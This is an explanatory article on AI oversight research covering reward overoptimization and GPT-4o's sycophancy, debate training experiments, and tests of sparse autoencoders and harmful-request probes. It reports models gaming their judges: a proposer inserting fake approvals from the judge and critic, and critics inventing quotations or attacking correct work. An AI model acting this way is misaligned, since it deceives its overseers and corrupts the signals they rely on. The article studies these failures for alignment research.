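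Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the metrics over the testers' impressions and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since promised to block launches over behavioral problems even when the metrics look good.

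This was not a controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once. It also described its explanation as an early assessment and published no curves, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. In the gold-model experiments, the labels were correct by definition and the reward model learned them imperfectly, whereas here the ratings themselves probably favored the wrong answers, so even a perfect model of them would have had the same flaw. Gao and colleagues had named this mismatch between labels and what people want as the main limitation of their study.

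### Can developers stop at the right time?

Many researchers see overoptimization as a manageable engineering problem. Its curves are smooth, so developers could estimate where the peak is and stop before it, or collect new labels once the policy has moved too far.

Recent work makes the first option more precise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much the gold score can improve, given *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*. The limit grows roughly in proportion to

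√min(log M, K).

Once *K* exceeds log *M*, adjusted for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, further optimization brings no more gain and may do harm. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on *M* explained about 95–99% of the variation in the peak gold score. If the gain follows the formula exactly, 500 times as many comparisons raise the peak by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or full policy training.

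For the second option, Gao and colleagues had calculated what would happen if developers divided the same total distance into *k* rounds and trained a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stayed the same, the gold score would rise by *bd* log *k*. In the earlier example with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, four rounds would raise the score at *d* ≈ 7.4 from zero to about 5.1, far above the single-round peak of 1.4.

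In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model supplying the labels. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, especially when each new reward model was trained on all the comparisons collected so far. For most methods the improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Policies that continued from an overoptimized version often failed to recover. Starting again from the original model was safer but limited how far the policy could improve.

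These results give good reason to expect that developers can control overoptimization where they have reliable labels. But every one of these studies used a gold score to find the peak. Gao and colleagues needed it to fit *a* and *b*, and Coste and colleagues chose the KL penalty strength that gave the best gold score. In ordinary RLHF, developers can pay people to compare outputs at several points in training and look for the decline, but this works only as long as people can tell which outputs are better. New labels have the same limitation. More thumbs-up ratings would not have corrected GPT-4o if users went on rewarding agreement, and evaluators with only a partial view would still miss what they can't see. Debate is one proposal for getting better judgments in such cases.

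Developers who can't see the peak could stop very early to be safe. In the best-of-n example, sampling ten answers per prompt already achieves 72% of the largest possible gain. But that figure depends on *a* and *b*, which the developers wouldn't know, and in Wang's experiments there was hardly any gain.

Afrin and Shihab proved that watching for disagreement among several judges can't reveal an error they all share. Each judge's score is the true quality of an answer plus that judge's error. If the answer were worse by some amount and every judge overrated it by that much more, the scores would be the same, so no analysis of the scores can distinguish the two cases. Detecting the error takes further assumptions or a measure of quality from outside the group, ideally two measures whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact automatic check and a separate judge. Exact automatic checks are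 possible for math problems and many programming tasks, but not for designing a transit system.

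## Training runs: what models learn when they are rewarded for winning debates

Unlike a reward model, a debate includes an opponent who gains by pointing out mistakes. But the opponent gains just as much when the judge makes a mistake in its favor. Debate works as a training method only if debaters expose each other's errors faster than they learn to exploit the judge's. Irving and his coauthors claimed in 2018 that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. That claim is about what good players can do, and it doesn't settle whether models in training learn to refute lies before they learn to exploit the judge.

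Researchers study debate training with problems whose answers they already know. One model, the proposer, writes a solution, and another, the critic, comments on it. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct, and the researchers reward the debaters based only on the judge's verdict. In these runs, they use the answer key only to measure whether the solutions improve and whether the verdicts are correct. For comparison, they train one proposer with the judge but no critic, and another directly on the answer key, which shows roughly how well a proposer could do with a perfect judge.

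Before 2025 the evidence was mildly encouraging. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained a model to debate about stories that the judge couldn't read, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. But judges did almost as well when the two sides never saw each other's arguments, so refutation seemed to contribute little.

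### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. The model played both the proposer, Alice, and the critic, Bob. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was a smaller model that could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. It voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the rest.

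Without Bob, Alice learned to hack the judge. She inserted fake comments from the judge or Bob into her solutions, approving her work. She did this about 90% of the time by the time training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile, one at a time, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. Alice assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and that the secretary would type it first, which gives 128 orders. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might type some of the older letters before it arrives, so the correct answer is 704. Alice added invented remarks to her solution in which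 Bob found no flaws and the judge approved. She also wrote "Easy win." The real judge accepted her answer.

With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when she trained against the judge alone and 77.3% when she trained on the answer key. Debate therefore recovered about

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

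of the gap. The improvement is only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the peak. Without Bob, accuracy fell, as in the overoptimization experiments, while with Bob it stayed level. This matters most on tasks without an answer key, where developers can't tell when to stop.

The comparison isn't quite even, though. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. After the same number of steps, training had therefore optimized Alice less against the judge, which could delay hacking even if Bob did nothing useful. But less optimization doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

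### Why the critic needed a word limit

Bob could reason privately at any length, but the researchers limited his visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early runs without a limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

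The researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But they rewarded him only for votes against Alice, and by the end he rarely conceded. The incentives could also override a bad instruction. When the researchers told Alice to give convincing wrong answers, she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems.

A further experiment suggests why exploiting the judge can be faster than exposing errors. The researchers cut the training data to a fifth. The model trained on the answer key then did much better on the problems it had practiced than on new ones, while the model trained against the judge had a smaller gap between its rewards on old and new problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a trick that fools the judge once can work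 on almost every question, but a critic has to find the flaw in each solution separately.

In the other experiment, they trained Bob with the answer key. He learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when they rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. An opponent can correctly classify a solution as wrong and still be unable to convince the judge.

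### Better solutions and worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of a July 2026 study, in which another team trained debaters on an easier set of competition problems. The debaters were versions of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, and the main judge was a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. In the longer of two formats, the proposer answered the critique and the critic then gave the final reply.

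The solutions improved in every run. With the small judge, debate produced better solutions than training a proposer alone, but worse ones than training on the answer key. In the longer format, however, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh language, calling sound work incomplete or inadequate. Sometimes it first agreed that a solution appeared correct, then denounced it in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same tactics also worked on a stronger judge, but more slowly.

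Solutions can improve under such a judge because training compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above average. Suppose a judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, but harsh critiques later reduce those rates to 20% and 5%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct one is still four times as likely to win as a wrong one. If the critic won every time, the scores would no longer favor correct solutions. This may have happened when Google DeepMind set no limit on how much Bob could write.

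The July team blamed the rules, under which the critic gained only by persuading the judge that a solution was wrong, had no incentive to be honest, and always spoke last. They suggested imposing a large penalty whenever the proposer can identify a critique as unfounded, and having both debaters make their final statements at the same time. They didn't know whether such changes would make the rules robust or whether subtler failures would keep appearing. Barnes and Christiano had revised their rules in much the same way in 2019, until they encountered a tactic that no rule change could stop.

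Both suggestions have weaknesses. Somebody has to decide which critiques are unfounded, and in training that would be the judge the critic is already fooling. Kenton and colleagues gave Alice the last word in runs with a deliberately weakened judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than fifty words. In the runs without a rebuttal, Bob had started inventing quotations from Alice's solutions. Letting Alice reply made the verdicts more accurate and the solutions almost as good as those reached with the normal judge, but Alice also began writing in capitals and accusing Bob.

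The July results come from a single random seed, and the team put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison. Kenton and colleagues add that the debaters could already solve most of the problems, and they think the team limited the debaters' reasoning for that reason. Still, critics in both studies learned to exploit the judge, even though the studies used different models and problems.

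### Does the critic have to be an opponent?

An honest second opinion might help a judge as much as a trained opponent would. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied critics that could agree or disagree with a solution and were not rewarded for either choice. The study tested five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, mostly by helping the judge reject wrong solutions.

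In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's argument without checking it. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20b, did its own verification in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in any of the successful pairs.

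An updated account, *When does debate help a weak judge*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, casts doubt on even some of the successes. In one successful pair, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Part of the drop probably arose because the critic made its mistakes on harder questions, but the three concluded that judges were likely just approving whatever the critic concluded. That helps if the critic is honest but would be disastrous with a critic like Bob. One reader objected that a critic with no reason to mislead is part of a "scaffolded grader" and doesn't test adversarial debate.

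Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges but did not consistently help AI judges. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training with best-of-n sampling, generating 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then favoring the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on programming problems and formal proofs, but selecting the most effective critiques made almost no further difference to the solutions' accuracy. In Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, debate with an untrained critic did no better than training against the judge alone, and Kenton and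 colleagues concluded that Alice and Bob have to learn together.

The difference in method may explain this. Best-of-n sampling picks answers separately for each question, so it is unlikely to produce a trick that works on all of them, such as Alice's impersonations. A trained critic may help only once the proposer has learned such tricks. Both results are tentative because Arcadia Alignment's main experiments used only 28 questions.

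### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't object in principle to a critic that lies, because developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training. Bob, the critic, matters only to the extent that he improves that answer. They compare him to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts. The July results support this view to some extent, because the solutions improved while the critiques got worse. The July team agreed that this might be acceptable to someone who cares only about the solutions, but thought the judge hacking might be their most important finding.

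Even on this view, a lying critic causes practical problems. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the word limit that keeps Bob from hacking the judge can also keep him from explaining a subtle mistake. They also suggest sometimes running the full debate after training to catch bad behavior. A critic that objects to everything would be little help with this, since its objections carry no information.

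Brown-Cohen and Kenton want debate mainly because a model that earns rewards by cheating may become more willing to cheat in general. Alice and Bob are the same network, so by the same reasoning, rewarding it for made-up quotations when it plays Bob could also make it less honest when it plays Alice. Kenton and colleagues leave the effects of debate training on deception and scheming to future work.

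The hardest problem for the defense-attorney view is its assumption that developers can tell whether the answers are improving. In these experiments, they could check the answer key. If the models were instead debating the design of an experiment, a critic that won more often might be finding more flaws or lying more effectively, and developers couldn't tell which from the verdicts alone.

In the original proposal, each debater chose an answer, so nobody had to defend a false one. In the newer design, Bob's reward encourages him to attack every solution, including correct ones. Prover-estimator debate avoids this because the estimator can assign a high probability to a sound claim.

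### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first full attempt to train language models on this protocol. They used two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and questions about long stories. Larger language models stood in for the human judge. The estimator learned from the correct labels at every iteration, and the prover learned from its rewards every fifth iteration.

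The training failed. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from a run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%. An 8-billion-parameter model did no better in 120 iterations, which took four days.

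Guan and Hou report that the debaters fell into degenerate strategies, either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or playing in ways that conveyed no information. They blame a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training. Their measurements give little support to the claim about exploitation. The prover's KL divergence from the original model stayed almost flat, so its behavior had barely changed. It had little chance to change in the main run, which had at most 20 updates.

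Guan and Hou say their test is too small to cast doubt on the theorem. The theorem assumes a prover that can build stable arguments, but these models could hardly produce related subclaims. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator directly on correct labels instead of on the game's rewards.

But the experiment does illustrate a gap in the theory, which describes debaters without showing that training will ever produce them. Poor subclaims made the verdicts noisy, so the estimator learned little from them, and its erratic estimates gave the prover no clear signal. Guan and Hou suggest first training the estimator by itself on a cleaned-up set of subclaims. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues more generally that research on scalable oversight should center on learning.

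### Why these experiments don't test obfuscated arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that an opponent can't efficiently refute an obfuscated argument. Wrong solutions to contest problems, however, are usually easier to expose. Bob can solve the problem in his private reasoning, compare his answer with Alice's, and look for the step where their solutions diverge. In one debate, Alice gave a minimum value that required an equation to have three positive roots. Bob pointed out in a few sentences that at this value the equation has only one real root, and the judge correctly ruled against her. Even without Bob's help, the judge can often work out the answer and compare it with Alice's.

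Debate's success in these settings is also no evidence that an honest debater could cope with an obfuscated argument, because the debates are too short. Bob gets a single critique of at most 150 words, and nobody splits the argument into smaller claims. Elasky and colleagues note that the concern about obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their format. Guan and Hou did split claims, but they kept the trees shallow and didn't measure obfuscation. Arnesen and colleagues had warned in 2024 that stronger models might discover obfuscated arguments.

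Researchers could test for obfuscation on questions whose answers they already know. For example, they could multiply two secret primes and stage a debate about the factors of the product. But Barnes and Christiano worried more about physics, where researchers would have to find long arguments whose conclusions they know to be false, then establish that a competent opponent can't locate the error. Guan and Hou propose building benchmarks with deep argument trees and hidden flaws, but only once the basic training works.

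## Controls and known answers: do sparse autoencoders find the features a model uses?

Sparse autoencoders learn from a model's activations without human labels, so they don't depend on a judge, whom a critic can mislead when the judge sees only what the debaters write. But they rest on the assumption that if units reconstruct a model's activations sparsely and look interpretable, the model computes with those units. Researchers have tested this assumption by running autoencoders on untrained networks and on artificial data whose true features the researchers chose.

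### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Superposition can make a single neuron respond to several concepts, but Bricken and colleagues found another cause. They imagined a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires in only one context, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires in two, the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favors a neuron that responds to two contexts. They gave up on designing language models whose neurons each respond to one concept, and instead tried to separate the concepts after training.

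A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps. The encoder computes the strength of each feature from the activations **x**:

fᵢ(**x**) = max(0, **w**ᵢ · **x** + cᵢ),

where **w**ᵢ is a list of weights and cᵢ a constant. The decoder then adds up the feature directions, weighted by these strengths, to get the reconstruction **x̂**. In the original version, training minimizes

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**).

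The developers choose λ to set the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

As an example, suppose a model uses one neuron for "dog" and another for "golden retriever". A text about some other dog produces the activations (3, 0). A text about a golden retriever produces (3, 4), since golden retrievers are dogs too. An autoencoder can describe the second text in two ways, both without any error:

| Description of (3, 4) | Total strength | Loss if λ = 0.1 |
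|---|---|---|
| "Dog" (1, 0) at strength 3 and "golden retriever" (0, 1) at strength 4 | 7 | 0.7 |
| A single feature (0.6, 0.8) at strength 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

The model uses the first description, but the second has the lower loss. Training therefore favors an autoencoder whose "dog" feature doesn't activate on golden retrievers. Researchers call this absorption. Many newer designs limit the number of active features instead of penalizing how strongly they activate, but these designs also favor the second description because it needs only one feature.

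The loss doesn't depend on what the rest of the model does with the activations. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged this, and said that features could in theory reflect patterns in the text but play no part in the model's computation. They saw an advantage in a loss that ignored a feature's effects, because they could then use those effects as an independent check. For instance, removing a feature for Arabic script made their model worse at predicting Arabic text. They also had an annotator rate features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where a score above 8 meant that an interpretation was quite convincing.

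Such checks take a lot of work, and autoencoders often have tens of thousands of features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers had applied the method to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet by 2024. Scaling it to larger models was once a main goal of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. At this scale researchers rely on automated scores, which the DeepMind team considered useful but possibly biased.

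### Splicing the reconstruction into the model

One common test replaces a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts text. Bricken and colleagues found that a reconstruction from 4,096 features did 21% as much damage as setting the activations to zero, so the features recovered 79% of what the layer contributes. An autoencoder with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. The researchers warned that such percentages can mislead, because they expect a long tail of rare features, and each further gain would require more of them.

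The splicing test also can't detect absorption. In the dog example the reconstruction is perfect, so the model would behave exactly as before, even though the "dog" feature misses golden retrievers. A good result shows that the features together preserve the information the model needs, but every one of them could still be the wrong unit.

### Gaps, splits and repeated runs

Real features have gaps like the one in the example. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text of Bricken and colleagues' model, but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. In a random sample, though, the feature was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". Another feature for Arabic script was active in exactly those places. A search for Arabic text using only the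 first feature would have missed them, and a feature that seemed to detect deception might have similar gaps.

The number of features for a concept also depends on the size of the autoencoder. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 they found three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 they found many more. They called this feature splitting and saw it as a gain in resolution, with one feature in a small autoencoder summarizing several in a larger one. They conjectured that an autoencoder of unlimited size would find an ideal set of features. Resolution may explain the base64 features, but it is harder to explain absorption this way, because a "dog" feature that leaves out golden retrievers isn't a summary of more specific dog features.

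If autoencoders find a model's real units, separate runs should agree. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their model from different random starting points, with an autoencoder for each. The typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other run, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Many features therefore had a recognizable counterpart, but often not an identical one. Differences between the two models could account for some of the disagreement. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders learn different features even when trained on the same data.

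### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so a score that measures learned concepts should be low for it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained autoencoders on both versions and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A 70-billion-parameter language model wrote an explanation of each feature from texts that activated it. It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts were the ones that activated the feature.

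The trained and random networks got similar scores in many settings. Scores were near chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. The trained and random networks' curves overlapped for the largest model, but the gap was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier test by Bricken and colleagues, who shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and found many features for single tokens, and others they couldn't make sense of.

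Defenders of the method can reply that a random network still carries the structure of its inputs, a point that Heap and colleagues make themselves. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of features, **x** = D**z**, where most entries of **z** are zero. Multiplying by random weights W gives

W**x** = (WD)**z**,

which is a combination of the same features in new directions. An autoencoder that finds features for individual words in a random network may be describing correctly what the network passes along. In toy experiments, random networks even made unstructured inputs look sparser.

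This is a good defense of the autoencoder, but not of the score. One feature in an untrained network fired on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or Asics shoes. An explanation that only names the word can predict where such a feature fires, so the feature can score well without representing a concept.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models it was more spread out in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens while still fitting their explanations. In random networks, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Autoencoders therefore seem to find more abstract features in trained models, but the average score doesn't show how many.

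### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the model. They trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and compared them with three handicapped versions. One kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, one could move them only a limited distance, and one kept random encoder weights, so that chance largely decided what each feature responded to. These are the results for one popular design in a middle layer:

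| | Fully trained | Fixed directions | Nearly fixed directions | Fixed encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Detecting a concept from five features | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In the editing test, a researcher might use the features to make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French. The nearly fixed version scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

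None of the three baselines tested by Korznikov and colleagues matches fully trained autoencoders on every measure. Their conclusion that the baselines match is generous, because it relies on the best baseline for each measure. Across models and layers, the trained autoencoder was significantly better at detecting a concept from one feature in 21 of 30 comparisons, and at editing in 20 of 30.

Training could also move the nearly fixed directions far enough to capture a good deal about the model, so they are less random than they sound. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that a random direction has practically no chance of starting out that close to a given feature, but it can move much closer to the feature without breaking this limit. For example, if a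 random direction **r** is at right angles to a feature **f**, the direction 0.8**r** + 0.6**f** is allowed and has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31, and it lowered the editing score only to 0.68.

The completely fixed versions are the cleaner control. In this layer they do much worse at reconstruction and editing, but fixed random directions are almost as good as learned ones at detecting a concept from one feature. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

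### Data with known features

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to compare with the ones an autoencoder finds, so Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from known features. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding up about 20 out of 3,200 features with random directions. They gave every autoencoder the right total number of features and the right number active in each activation.

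When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs reconstructed about 67% of the variation but found almost none of the features. For one of them, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them.

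Features in real models probably differ greatly in frequency. In a second data set, the most common features could be 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. All four designs now rebuilt 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. They found almost only the most frequent ones. This weakens the hope, expressed in *Toy Models of Superposition*, of ruling out deception by listing every feature, because the list would probably omit a feature for something a model seldom does.

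In this data the features occur independently of each other, which is unrealistic. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more elaborate test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Most of the features form trees, where a feature can occur only with its parent, as "golden retriever" occurs only with "dog". The autoencoders had room for only 4,096 features, to imitate those trained on real models, which are presumably also too small to represent every feature.

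The best design, Matryoshka, trains nested groups of features, each of which must reconstruct the activations on its own. Its features detected the true ones with an average F1 score of about 0.88. (F1 combines the share of a detector's detections that are correct with the share of cases it catches.) Simple classifiers trained with labels reached 0.97. The design with the best reconstructions had poor features, and when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the true features more tightly, its features got worse even as its reconstructions improved.

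Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same data, but with their own settings and measure of recovery. TopK did best, and Matryoshka, which did best in the other study, did worst. Because the results depend so much on the setup, it is unwise to treat 7–9% as a fixed property of the method.

When autoencoders fail on a real model, defenders often suggest that some of the model's concepts aren't directions at all. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could rule this out for their artificial data because they had built it from directions, so they blamed the autoencoders' design and training. They hope that better designs will close the gap, but they acknowledge that artificial data may lack important properties of real networks, and that nobody knows how many features or how much correlation to include. Good results on artificial data may therefore not carry over to real models. TopK did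 best on both kinds of artificial data, but on Gemma its handicapped versions remained competitive with the trained one, as was true of the other designs.

Improving the training also requires a reliable way to tell which of two autoencoders is better. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the scores in SAEBench, the standard test suite. Two of them could get worse as an autoencoder trained for longer. Chanin then trained four similar variants of one design three times each. Only 7 of 34 measures could reliably distinguish the variants, and four of those seven assess reconstruction. Automated interpretability gave nearly the same score each time Chanin repeated it on one autoencoder. But nobody can check it against artificial data, because made-up features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

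### Modeling the computation

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the model computes the next activations from them. A transcoder learns to reproduce a component's output from its input, also with few active features, so its features can replace the component. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders whose features read from one layer and can contribute to every later one, then replaced the neurons of a small 18-layer model with these features.

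With 10 million features, the substitute predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the two models probably agree more often on ordinary text. But the substitute kept the original attention layers, which move information between tokens, so the transcoder had to reproduce only part of the computation.

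Ameisen and colleagues explain a particular answer by drawing an attribution graph, which traces how the words of a prompt activate features and how these features influence each other and the output. In one example, the model is given the letter N and completes the acronym for an invented "National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each promoting the first letter of its word.

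For these graphs, they add the transcoder's errors back in and hold the attention patterns fixed. The outputs match the original exactly only because of the added errors, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt entirely through features. The rest came from the error terms, which the graph leaves unexplained. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the share traced through features was 37%.

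Letting features span several layers makes the graphs easier to read but can hide real steps. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other from layer to layer. A cross-layer transcoder merges these repeated steps. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does use the repeated steps, the simpler graph is wrong about how it works.

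They therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing features in the original model. The graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean the rankings matched perfectly. This test gives better evidence than an interpretability score because it compares the explanation with the model's behavior. Other researchers can also run such tests. A team from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations has published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) presents a public library that its developers tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

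Larger transcoders match the original model's outputs more often, but they don't predict the effects of interventions any better. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to activations in the original model and in the version that underlies the graph. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew from layer to layer. With larger transcoders, the directions agreed slightly less and the sizes differed more. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the errors in size arise because they froze the steps in which the model rescales its activations.

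## Comparison with simple methods: do sparse autoencoders help on practical tasks?

Researchers first judged autoencoders by how their features looked and by scores such as reconstruction accuracy. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent the first half of 2024 improving such scores, then began to ask what it could do with autoencoders. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), admitted to having learned little from improving the scores.

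If a sparse autoencoder finds the concepts a model uses in its computations, it should help with tasks outside interpretability research, such as detecting dangerous requests. Researchers also have to compare its results with a baseline, meaning a simpler existing method. A feature that catches most dangerous requests is of little use if a simpler classifier catches nearly all of them.

### Detecting harmful requests

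In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Their baseline, a linear probe, gives a weight to every number in the activations, so it can pick up any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless examples. The team expected a probe limited to a few autoencoder features to avoid this. If one feature represented danger and another violence, a probe built from them should also work on new prompts.

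The researchers took harmful requests from one public collection and ordinary instructions from another. They disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, for example by asking it to play a role. They also turned harmful text into innocent requests by asking the model only to count the words in the text. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other collections and included two new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

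The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The autoencoders had been trained on general text, and further training on conversations closed only about half the gap.

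Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the probes' scores by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. After the extra training, the drop on unfamiliar prompts was 0.039. The reconstructions had therefore lost information that a probe needs to generalize, no matter how many features it uses.

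The autoencoders did help the team clean up the data. One of the features that best separated the two collections seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realized that only the harmless collection contained questions. Correcting such differences presumably helped the linear probe too, so the final scores understate the autoencoders' contribution.

Smith and colleagues couldn't tell why the feature probes did worse. The model might not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have trouble representing it. Or the autoencoders might have missed the right concepts, or captured accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones.

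The team decided to give fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. This study alone wouldn't have led it to do so, but other groups had found similar problems when using autoencoders to probe models, steer them and remove knowledge from them. The team thought that autoencoders and related methods such as transcoders were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, and might never do so. It kept them as a tool and encouraged others to study their limitations.

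### A test on 113 datasets

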